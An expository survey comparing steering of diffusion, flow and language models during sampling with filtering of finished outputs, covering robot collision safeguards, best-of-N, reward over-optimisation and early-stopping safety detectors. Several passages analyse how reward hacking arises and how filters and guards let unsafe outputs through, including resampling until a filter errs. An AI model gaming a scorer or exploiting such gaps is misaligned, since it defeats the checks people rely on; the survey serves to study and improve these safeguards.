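# Steering generative policies during sampling versus filtering their finished outputs

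## How a sample is built in steps, and where one can intervene

Diffusion models, flow models and language models are generative models, which learn from many examples to produce new images, movements or texts of the same kind. They build each output in many small steps, starting from random noise or empty text. Some outputs are unwanted, such as a violent picture or a movement that hits a bystander, and developers can intervene at two main points. Steering changes the steps while the output is still forming. An output filter checks the finished result and then releases it, blocks it or sends it back for another try.

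A robot working next to a person needs either steering during sampling or filtering of its finished outputs. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. The arm was not allowed to touch the person. A diffusion model trained on 50 demonstrations of the task controlled the arm. Without any safeguard, it finished the task in 77% of test runs, but in every run the arm kept moving at moments when it could have touched the person, on average for 67% of the time.

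Römer and colleagues use a filter to handle cases where the model produces a path that runs through the person's hand. The filter takes the finished path, computes everywhere the arm and the hand could reach in the next moments, and brakes the arm if the two regions might meet. The arm slows or stops but never leaves its path. With the filter on, the runs contained no violations and the success rate was 80%.

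*Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (Guo and Kavraki, 2026) describes a method that steers the arm around an obstacle by changing the path while the model is still computing it, whereas the filter makes the arm wait for the hand to move away. At each sampling step, the method measures how close the planned motion comes to the obstacle and shifts the plan slightly away from it. The remaining steps turn the shifted plan into a motion that still resembles the demonstrations. In the trials, the obstacle was a piece of foam that an experimenter kept moving through the arm's workspace. The steered arm completed 62 of 82 trials without touching the foam, compared with 3 of 18 for the unsteered arm.

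### Policies and action chunks

A policy is a rule that turns what a robot or software agent observes into what it does next. A generative policy is a generative model whose samples lead to these actions, such as a robot's next movements or a software agent's next message. The base model is the trained generator sampling without steering or filtering.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought diffusion models into this role. Its policy takes in the latest camera images and produces a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out only the first part of the chunk, then takes new images and samples a new chunk. In the block-sorting experiment, a chunk held 16 actions and the arm executed six of them, at 33 milliseconds each, before replanning, so it made about five new plans a second.

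The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives two reasons for producing actions in chunks rather than one at a time. Large models are slow, and a chunk provides several movements from one run. Actions predicted together also fit together better. Chi and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a robot that can push a block from the left or from the right. If it drew each action separately, one could belong to the left-hand plan and the next to the right-hand plan.

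Chunks also help with safety, because a safeguard can inspect a stretch of future motion. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* that a filter that corrects single actions cannot react until a collision is imminent, and then has to make a large, disruptive correction.

### Three ways to build a sample

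A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, the developers take a real example x₀ (an image, or an action chunk from a demonstration) and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜ·x₀ + σₜ·ε

Here t is the noise level. As t rises, αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows, until only noise is left. The network takes xₜ and t as input and predicts the noise, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared error. Sampling runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. Each intermediate result is an unfinished sample. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as moving from coarse structure to fine detail, and traces the possibility of steering to this gradual refinement. A diffusion policy differs from an image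 model only in that x is a chunk of actions and the network also receives the robot's observations at every step. Chi and colleagues trained theirs with 100 noise levels but sampled in 10 steps, which took a tenth of a second.

Flow models replace the noise prediction with a velocity. Training draws a straight line between a real example and a noise sample, xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, so that t = 1 is noise and t = 0 is the finished sample. (Many papers run the clock in the other direction, which flips the signs.) The network learns the velocity along that line, ε − x₀. To sample, one starts from noise and takes N steps of size h = 1/N against this velocity:

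xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h·v(xₜ, t)

The flow is usually curved even though the training lines are straight, because many lines pass through the same point and the network can only learn their average velocity there, which changes as the sample moves. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) explains that a single step is exact only if the flow is straight; otherwise, more steps improve accuracy but take more time. Robot builders keep the number of steps low. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a robot model with 552 billion parameters, turns noise into a chunk of 16 actions in four steps, so there are only four moments at which anyone could steer it.

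Plain flow sampling is also random only in its starting noise. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), a paper on a surgical robot, the starting noise fully determines the chunk once the observation, the network and the step settings are fixed. One can therefore choose the output by choosing the starting noise.

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The unfinished sample is the first part of the text, and ordinary sampling never revises it, whereas a diffusion sampler for images or movements adjusts every part of the output at every step. Some text models, however, are diffusion models that start from a row of blanks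 and fill them in, and some robot models write their actions as tokens. Guo and Kavraki exclude those robot models from their method because they have no estimate of the full chunk of actions until the end.

### The clean estimate

A scorer is anything that judges an output, such as a classifier, a reward model that predicts human ratings, a distance, or a collision test. Most scorers are designed to judge finished outputs, and a half-denoised plan is mostly noise. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that safety constraints do not apply to such a plan. It may cross an obstacle even if the finished plan does not, and forcing every noisy version to obey the constraint can distort the sampling and spoil the result.

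Diffusion and flow models offer a way round this. If the network can predict the noise in xₜ, one can subtract it and see what is left. Solving the two mixing formulas for x₀ gives the clean estimate, the model's current prediction of the finished sample:

diffusion: x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ·ε̂) / αₜ

flow: x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v(xₜ, t)

Here ε̂ is the network's noise prediction. The diffusion version is a form of Tweedie's formula from statistics. The estimate takes almost no extra computation, since the sampler computes ε̂ or v for its next step anyway. Guo and Kavraki apply their collision measure to this estimate, and Giaretta and colleagues apply their constraints to it.

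The clean estimate approximates an average over all the finished samples consistent with xₜ, so it can be a poor prediction of what the model will do. Suppose the demonstrations pass a hand on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Early in sampling, when both are still possible, the average of the two paths runs through the hand. The estimate improves only once the noise has fallen far enough for one side to become much more likely.

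### The shared target

What should a safeguard aim for? "Only good outputs" is too weak, since an arm that never moves would satisfy it. The usual answer is to keep the base model's habits and shift them toward high scores. Write p(x) for the probability that the base model produces x, r(x) for the score of x, and λ for the strength of the preference. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

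p(x)·exp(λr(x))

With λ = 0 this is the base model. As λ grows, high-scoring outputs come to dominate, but never ones the base model could not produce. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this target strikes the best balance between a high average score and closeness to the base model, when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by 1/λ. Asking for a labelled category fits the same form. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x carries the label, then by Bayes' theorem λ = 1 yields exactly the base model's outputs with that label.

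A yes-or-no constraint can also be written this way, with r equal to zero for permitted outputs and minus infinity for forbidden ones, so that exp(λr) is 1 or 0. The target is then the base model's distribution with the forbidden outputs removed and the rest scaled up. If the arm goes left of the hand in 50% of samples, right in 30% and through it in 20%, the target is 62.5% left and 37.5% right. A filter that discards every forbidden plan and draws again already produces these proportions.

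### The value function

Steering can reach the same target, provided it has one extra piece of knowledge. The value function is the expected final weight of an unfinished sample if the base model completes it:

h(xₜ) = E[exp(λr(x₀)) | xₜ]

Diffusion theory calls it the Doob h-function. For a yes-or-no constraint it is just the probability that the finished sample will be acceptable. Exact steering multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next state by the value of that state and divides by the value of the present one:

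p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · h(xₜ₋₁) / h(xₜ)

Suppose the base model moves from its present state to B or C with equal probability, and that 90% of completions from B are safe but only 30% of those from C. The value of the present state is the average, 0.6. The corrected probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 75% for B and 25% for C. If one let many samples finish and kept only the safe ones, the same shares would have passed through B and C.

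The same holds over a whole run. When the corrected probabilities of all the steps are multiplied, every intermediate value cancels, because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the base model's probability of the run times exp(λr(x₀)), divided by the value of the starting noise. The starting noise needs the same correction, and with it the finished samples follow the tilted distribution exactly. Uehara and colleagues state this as a theorem and note that equivalent results exist for language models. For flow models, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, first replace the deterministic path with a randomised one whose samples have the same distribution at every moment. They choose the added noise so that start and finish are independent, which means the start needs no correction. In this setting the reweighting becomes a push along the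 gradient of log h, which guidance methods try to imitate.

Unfortunately h is almost never available. It is an average over everything the base model might still do, so estimating it honestly means completing many samples from each unfinished state, at each step. Dandapanthula and Boffi call it intractable in general and cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic scores, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Practitioners average over a few completions instead. Uehara and colleagues add a second obstacle: even with h in hand, a continuous sample has too many possible next states to compare them all. (A language model is better off here, since its next token comes from a finite list.)

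The most common shortcut is to score the clean estimate and treat the result as the value. In the left-or-right example, the averaged path runs through the hand and gets the worst possible score, although every completion might be safe. A filter avoids this problem because it applies r to a finished sample. Steering has to rely on a forecast, and how well it has worked depends largely on how good the forecast is.

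### Three interventions, three yardsticks

Early stopping is a third option between steering and output filtering. It checks unfinished samples and abandons those that look bad, without altering the rest. Like steering, it requires a forecast of how a sample will turn out, but the base model generates the surviving samples without modification. Output filtering includes ranking as well as blocking. Best-of-N, for example, draws N finished samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Retraining the base model is a different remedy that changes p itself, and developers can still steer the retrained model or filter its outputs.

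These interventions can be compared by their effectiveness, side effects on quality, and resistance to circumvention. Effectiveness is how reliably a method prevents the unwanted output or raises the score. Side effects on quality are its effects on everything else, such as whether the arm still finishes its task or the image still looks like a photograph.

The first two can favor different methods. In a simulated test by Guo and Kavraki, an arm had to reach a goal past a box while keeping its gripper on the surface of an imaginary sphere. The base model hit the box in 54% of 200 episodes and reached the goal without a collision in 37%. A filter that replaced unsafe chunks with a safe stop eliminated collisions, but success barely changed, at 37.5%. Steering at its strongest setting left collisions in 2.5% of episodes and raised success to 71.5%. Anyone who cannot accept a single collision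 would choose the filter, and most others would steer. Part of the gap in success probably exists because the box stays in place, whereas a hand moves out of the way.

Quality tends to suffer in two ways. The first is distribution shift, when outputs, or the situations they lead to, depart from what the base model learned. Filters can cause it too. Römer and colleagues tried a filter that pushed the arm away from the person instead of braking it. The arm ended up in positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and it sorted blocks successfully 43% of the time, against 80% with braking. The second is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe this in image models, where stronger guidance toward a reward can produce unrealistic or degenerate pictures.

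Resistance to circumvention hardly matters for a box on a table, but it matters a great deal when someone wants the forbidden output and can reword a request, try it hundreds of times or, with a copy of the model, delete the safeguard. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to get forbidden output that succeed.

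## Rejecting, resampling and ranking finished outputs

An output filter needs only finished samples, so it works even on a model that users can reach only through an interface. A system can use the filter's result in four ways.

A system that filters finished outputs can block a failed one and release a refusal or a default action. A robot's default is usually to stop, as in Guo and Kavraki's box test. The system can also resample, discarding each failed output and drawing another until one passes. It can rank several outputs and keep the best, as in best-of-N. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-N as a random search for high-scoring outputs among the base model's samples. Or the system can repair the output, as the braking filter of Römer and colleagues did. A language model can attempt something similar by reading its earlier answers before it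 writes a new one.

### What resampling costs

Suppose a share p of the base model's outputs is acceptable and the draws are independent. Resampling always takes a first draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and the process starts again. The expected number of draws D therefore satisfies D = 1 + (1 − p)·D, which gives D = 1/p. Resampling takes an average of two draws when p = 50% and a hundred when p = 1%.

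A system that stops after the average number of draws needed will often have no acceptable output. All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1%, the average is 100 draws, and the chance that all 100 fail is about 37%. Getting that risk below 5% takes about 300 draws. The policy of Chi and colleagues took a tenth of a second per chunk, so 300 draws in a row would take half a minute. Drawing in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

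Resampling with a perfect filter samples exactly from the target distribution in the previous section. Let p(x) be the base model's probability of output x, and let p be the probability that a draw is acceptable, which is the sum of p(x) over all acceptable outputs. The process returns an acceptable x on draw k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹·p(x), because the first k − 1 draws must fail. Summing over all k gives p(x)/p, the target probability of x.

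Rejection sampling extends the idea to graded scores. The filter accepts x with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible score, and the accepted samples follow the tilted distribution. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ = 5, an output with score 0 passes only 0.7% of the time, so a model that rarely scores well may need well over a hundred draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the number of draws needed can grow exponentially as the preference for high scores gets stronger. Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance but does not sample the tilted distribution exactly.

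### What a fallible filter lets through

Real filters make mistakes in both directions. Let r now stand for the share of outputs that are unsafe, m for the share of unsafe outputs that the filter misses, and f for the share of safe outputs that it wrongly stops. Of all outputs, a share rm is unsafe and passes, and a share (1 − r)(1 − f) is safe and passes. The unsafe share of what the system releases is therefore

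rm / (rm + (1 − r)(1 − f))

With r = 5%, m = 10% and f = 2%, the filter passes 93.6% of outputs (0.5% unsafe and 93.1% safe), so about 0.53% of the outputs it passes are unsafe. False alarms hardly affect this figure, but they block safe outputs that make up 1.9% of all outputs.

The result depends heavily on r, which varies between requests. If 90% of the outputs sampled for a request are unsafe, then 48% of the outputs that pass the same filter are unsafe.

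This makes resampling riskier than it looks. Suppose the 5% arises because one request in twenty always produces unsafe outputs and the others never do. With blocking, 0.53% of releases are unsafe, as before. With unlimited resampling, the system retries each bad request until the filter wrongly passes an output, which takes ten tries on average if the filter's errors are independent. Every request then ends in a release, and 5% of releases are unsafe, the same as with no filter. A limit of three tries lowers the share to about 1.4%. A resampling system therefore has to be able to stop without releasing an output, and repeated failure on one request is a reason to refuse it.

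### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Ranking also changes the distribution of outputs. An output's rank u is the share of the base model's outputs that score below it, so the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability uᴺ. Differentiating gives N·uᴺ⁻¹, the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the base model's probability of producing an output of rank u. For N = 10, the very best outputs become ten times as likely, and an output of median rank becomes about fifty times less likely.

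The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor among the selected outputs. That is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/N. The result is

log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so the distance grows slowly while the compute required grows in proportion to N.

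Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each output is so rare that the same one is unlikely to be sampled twice, as with long texts, but it can be far off when there are few possible outputs. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

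Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the top one. This limit is already 80% with four samples and reaches 99% with 99. A win here means a higher score, and the scorer may be wrong.

### When a larger N makes the result worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising against imperfect reward models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As outputs diverged from the base model, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, peaked and then fell.

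The same thing happens on problems with a definite right answer. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, collected 512 answers per problem from each of three small language models on 1,319 school maths problems, and ranked them with an openly available reward model. As N grew, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, while the share of chosen answers that were correct peaked and then declined.

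Huang and colleagues explain this with a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

Here C measures how rare the better policy's outputs are under the base model, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary outputs. The first term shrinks as N grows because more draws give more chances of a good output. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a rare output up to N times as likely, which amplifies the effect of any scoring error on that output. A scorer that is accurate on average can still err badly on a few strange outputs, and with a large enough N, some of them will be drawn.

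Which mistakes matter most? For problems with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Everything below those two is irrelevant. If scores follow bell curves, the highest of n draws lies near μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the spread. For small N the means decide the contest, and for large N the spreads do. Suppose right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread. Accuracy then improves at first and later falls toward zero, with the turn at roughly

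N* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

If right answers have the higher mean and the wider spread, accuracy keeps rising toward 100%. If they have the lower mean but the wider spread, accuracy falls before it rises. If they have the lower mean and the narrower spread, it only falls.

To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues applied six highly ranked reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, which leads to a decline at large N. The point where the decline begins is very sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and spreads of 1 and 1.5, it begins at N ≈ 7. If the wider spread is 1.25 instead, it begins at about 3,000, more samples than most systems would draw.

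More training data for the scorer postpones the decline, but slowly. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the divergence from the base model. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no real improvement. By this formula, increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range covered in the experiments, raises the maximum gain by only 40%. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people, and best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples. The predicted curve fitted the peak gains well, although for the smallest scorer a plain log M fitted about equally well.

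### Choosing N and limiting the damage

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N is worth keeping. Huang and colleagues proved that it can fall short of the best possible result even with the ideal N, and proposed a replacement that also uses rejection sampling. The chance of acceptance rises linearly with the score above a cutoff, whereas the tilted distribution weights outputs exponentially by score. This keeps the number of draws manageable and stops a few extreme scores from dominating. In their tests on school maths problems, the new method's accuracy held roughly steady as N grew, while best-of-N's fell.

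Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and they observe that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated method in the earlier experiments. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success. Huang and colleagues use the average true reward, while Sriraman and Block use the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen output beats one from the base model. A rare disaster counts as only one lost comparison in the win rate, however bad it is, but it can ruin the average. The win rate is therefore better suited to judging a chatbot's style than a robot's collisions. When outputs are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers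 find that best-of-N is optimal with the right N.

Too large an N still does harm in both analyses. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block draw N outputs and return a random one from the top N/M, so with N = 1,000 and M = 20 it comes from the best 50. This is in effect resampling with a pass mark that only the top 5% of outputs reach. Drawing more samples makes the pass mark more precise without raising it, so N can grow safely, but someone still has to choose M.

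Schweisthal and colleagues choose N for best-of-N using records of past outputs whose true quality is known, with one output per prompt. They weight each record by how much more often best-of-N would select it than a single draw would, which depends only on its rank. They then pick the N whose improvement over a single draw has the highest lower confidence bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. In a test with a strong base model and a weak scorer, always using N = 256 often did worse than a single draw. This rule picked a harmful N less often than choosing the N with the highest estimated improvement did. The estimates become imprecise at large N because few past outputs resemble the ones best-of-N would select.

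Yano and colleagues decide when to stop sampling using only the scores, without any checked answers. They fit two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treat the curve with the higher average as the correct answers, and stop once N passes the estimated point where more samples start to lower accuracy. They always draw at least 32 samples. With a reward model especially prone to over-optimisation, the rule improved accuracy and saved samples on problems where best-of-N declines, but did not improve accuracy where more samples help. The rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which is least certain on the hardest problems.

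Other remedies change how outputs are scored. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the scoring pessimistic without retraining the reward model. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

Ranking alone doesn't help if all N outputs are bad, because it still returns the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a scorer on choices that included rejecting every option, so that a score above zero means an output is acceptable, not just better than the others. In their experiment, a small language model was supposed to continue film reviews in a positive tone. As N rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable texts the scorer approved increased from 104 to 210, because more draws gave it more chances to overrate a bad text.

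The proposed fix was to raise the pass mark as the number of draws grew. The system drew 16 texts and released the best if it scored above 0.60. Otherwise it drew 16 more, required a score of 0.75, and could abstain if nothing qualified. False approvals fell to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. The experiment was small and used a sentiment classifier instead of human judges, but in general a pass mark calibrated on single outputs is too lenient for the best of many.

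### Outputs the base model never proposes

Filtering can only choose among the outputs the base model produces. If the model sometimes moves a robot arm around the left side of a hand and sometimes around the right, ranking can pick the better side, but if it always reaches straight through, a filter can only stop the arm. An output that turns up once in a million draws takes a million draws on average to find, however good the scorer is. Sriraman and Block proved that, even with a perfect scorer, it can take about M draws to match a policy that makes good outputs M times as likely as the base model does.

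Changing what the model proposes gets around this limit. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) do this for language models with sequential reward filtering in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*. The model writes an answer and a reward model scores it. The system adds the answer to the prompt for the next attempt only if the score is above a threshold. After N attempts, it returns the highest-scoring answer. The system never edits an answer directly, but each new attempt can build on earlier answers that passed the threshold.

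The theory treats a language model as a mixture of many writers with different habits. Good answers in the prompt make the model write more like the writer who would have produced them. This can take far fewer samples than best-of-N on hard problems but has no advantage on easy ones. The gain is limited because, in this theory, no prompt can make the right answer more likely than it is for the best writer in the mixture.

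In tests on five sets of maths and science questions, the method generally beat both best-of-N and a version that kept every earlier answer in the prompt. Its lead lasted or grew as N increased on the 500-problem MATH500 and the 2024 AIME competition, but the alternatives gradually caught up on the other three sets. The competition sets contain only 30 or 40 problems each, so small differences there mean little. On MATH500, thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, but accuracy dropped at 0.90, which let in weak answers, and at 0.99, which shut out nearly everything. When Yu and colleagues switched to a reward model that did not check the intermediate steps, accuracy slipped slightly at large N. They suspect over-optimisation, to which the method is more exposed because an overrated answer also influences later attempts.

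## Judging an unfinished sample and stopping it early

Filtering finished outputs wastes the computation used to generate each rejected sample. Early stopping saves some of that computation but, like steering, it needs a scorer that works on unfinished samples, and scorers built for finished outputs work poorly on them.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (*FlowGuard*, 2026) interrupted nine image generators at step 20 of 50, turned the partly denoised data into pictures and ran existing detectors of nudity, violence and other unsafe content on them. Falconsai, a classifier for finished images, flagged every picture from every generator. LlavaGuard, a larger model that judges images against a written safety policy, missed every unsafe picture from two of the generators. Such detectors learn from clear images, so their training does not prepare them for heavy noise.

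To judge an unfinished sample, developers can train the scorer on noisy samples, apply it to the generator's estimate of the clean sample, or read the generator's internal activations, which are the numbers its network computes while making each prediction.

### Training on noisy samples

To train a scorer on noisy samples, developers save the intermediate states of many complete runs and label each state by whether the finished image was unsafe. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that a run in a given state will end in an unsafe image. For a yes-or-no constraint, this probability is one minus the value function h, so the classifier could also supply gradients for guidance.

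FlowGuard applies this idea to many generators at once. Image generators usually work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder network turns into pixels at the end. Latents differ in shape from one generator to another, and running the decoder at several steps is slow. FlowGuard therefore replaces the decoder with a linear map from the latent z to a small picture x̂:

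x̂ = W·z + b

Least squares fits W and b so that x̂ resembles the real decoder's image. About 100 examples are enough to produce a blurred but recognisable 128 × 128 pixel image. Each generator needs its own W and b, but all of them share one detector.

The picture is still noisy, so a low-pass filter comes next. It uses a Fourier transform to split the picture into coarse and fine patterns, deletes the fine ones and reassembles the rest. This removes much of the noise and keeps the broad shapes, which matter most for recognising what the image contains.

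The detector then trains on progressively noisier pictures. The first of four stages uses steps 30 to 49, where the image is nearly complete, and the last uses steps 20 to 30. A small penalty discourages inconsistent verdicts across steps of the same run. In use, FlowGuard checks a few early steps and ends the run if any score reaches the threshold, normally 0.5.

Yang and colleagues trained the detector on five generators and fitted only the linear map for four others. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that are unsafe and the share of unsafe images that the detector flags. At step 20, F1 was 0.86 to 0.90 on the first five generators and 0.74 to 0.88 on the other four.

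The FlowGuard paper reports a gain of more than 30% over existing detectors. Averaged over the nine generators, FlowGuard's F1 was 0.85, against 0.68 for Falconsai, the best of the others. But Falconsai flagged every image, which gives an F1 of 0.68 when about half the images are unsafe. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, one of the held-back generators, FlowGuard's F1 barely exceeded Falconsai's (0.74 against 0.73). FlowGuard's accuracy was much better, at 80% against 58%, though it missed about a third of the unsafe images. The benchmark included no other detector designed for unfinished images, so it is better evidence for training on noisy images than for FlowGuard's particular design.

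Detection improved as the noise fell, with average F1 rising from about 0.75 at early steps to 0.95 at the end. A version trained without the gradual increase in noise peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25. It had adapted to one level of noise, and its F1 dropped to 0.67 by step 49, even though the images were almost clean by then and easier to judge.

Yang and colleagues also report that the linear map needed less than 500 MiB of graphics memory, while the full decoder needed about 3,100 MiB for one image and over 28,000 MiB for a batch of fifty. The time to produce the pictures fell from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. These savings are relative to running the full decoder on unfinished images. Stopping a run early also saves the remaining denoising steps.

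### Clean estimates and activations

In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) score the clean estimate instead. In one nine-step example, the estimate showed a recognisable scene after two or three steps, while the latent still looked like noise. They could not simply reuse a detector trained on finished images, because the estimate blends many possible images, so they trained the detector further on estimates from actual runs.

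On five generators, a detector that decided after 44% to 50% of the steps had an F1 only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a detector that saw the finished image. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also decodes the clean estimate to look for unsafe content, and trains a small probe to predict the results of that slower procedure.

Activations can reveal even more at an early stage. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) bases its detector on the observation that the early steps largely determine the image, even if the prompt changes late in the run. Most image generators follow a prompt by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract one set of the resulting activations from the other at steps 5, 10 and 15 of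 50, then feed the averages and typical sizes of the differences to a linear classifier. They trained it on 144 examples of the unwanted content and 256 harmless ones.

The classifier caught 92% to 96% of unsafe requests on each of five generators, with the threshold set to stop 5% of harmless requests. Stopping at step 15 cut run time by 61% to 72%. A complete run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 2.4 seconds in these tests, so the 8.1 seconds Yang and colleagues measured for decoding with the same generator looks like an unusually slow baseline.

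The high detection rate needs careful interpretation because Li and colleagues count a request as unsafe by its prompt, whether or not the image would have turned out unsafe. Subtracting the run without the prompt isolates the prompt's influence, so the classifier may be detecting dangerous requests more than dangerous images. That is useful for blocking requests but would not help choose between a good and a bad image from the same prompt.

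### When to stop

Li and colleagues' classifier caught about 87% of unsafe requests at step 5 and 94.5% at step 15, when it used all three readings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and would produce unsafe images. Stopping at step 5 would prevent about 87 of those images and save 45 of the 50 steps on each, as much computation as generating 78 full images. Stopping at step 15 would prevent about 95 but save only 35 steps on each, the equivalent of 66 full images. Waiting until step 15 therefore prevents about eight more unsafe images but saves 12 fewer images' worth of computation. Either check would wrongly stop 45 of the 900 safe requests.

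False alarms cost computation too, if the user has to start again. Let r, m and f again be the unsafe share, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and let k be the fraction of the run completed before the check. If every wrongly stopped request succeeds on the second try, the net saving per request, as a share of a full run, is

r(1 − m)(1 − k) − (1 − r)·f·k

With r = 10%, this gives 7.4% at step 5 and 5.3% at step 15. If fewer than about 2% of a service's requests are unsafe, the check at step 15 uses more computation than it saves, and the service would need another reason to stop early.

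The comparison also overstates how well the check at step 5 works, because the threshold was set on the test prompts to get exactly 5% false alarms. When Li and colleagues set thresholds on separate safe prompts, as a real service would have to, the check at step 5 wrongly stopped 16% of safe requests, compared with 4% for the combined check at step 15.

Early stopping saves more when the system resamples. If one output in ten is acceptable, resampling takes ten full runs on average. A perfect check 30% of the way through would reduce this to one full run and nine partial ones, which together use as much computation as 3.7 full runs. No real check is perfect, partly because some runs could still end in either an acceptable or an unacceptable output at that point.

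### Unfinished text

A half-written answer is readable, so a text scorer does not have to cope with noise, but the answer's meaning may still be unsettled. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins to say what one would need to synthesise a compound, which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

Classifiers trained on complete answers are poor at judging unfinished ones. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such classifier, Qwen3Guard, on a benchmark of answers that include the model's reasoning. Its F1 was 95% on complete answers, but when it checked the growing text after each sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point. Part of the problem is that every check is another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe passages and its errors are independent,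 20 checks will stop about 18% of safe answers.

Most chatbots show their text as they write it, so a guard can make two timing errors in addition to the usual false alarms and misses. It can stop a passage that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. A score for the whole answer doesn't show either error.

HaloGuard 2.0 is a small language model that estimates, at every token, the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the answer when that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. In training, the tokens of an unsafe answer count as safe until the harmful content begins and as unsafe after that.

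To measure a guard's timing, Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one that becomes harmful partway through and one that stays safe. The guard is right only if it stops the harmful answer and lets the safe one finish. An early version did this in 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and never stopped only the safe answer. A guard that judged the answers, even badly, would sometimes have done so, so this one was evidently judging the prompt, which both answers share. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

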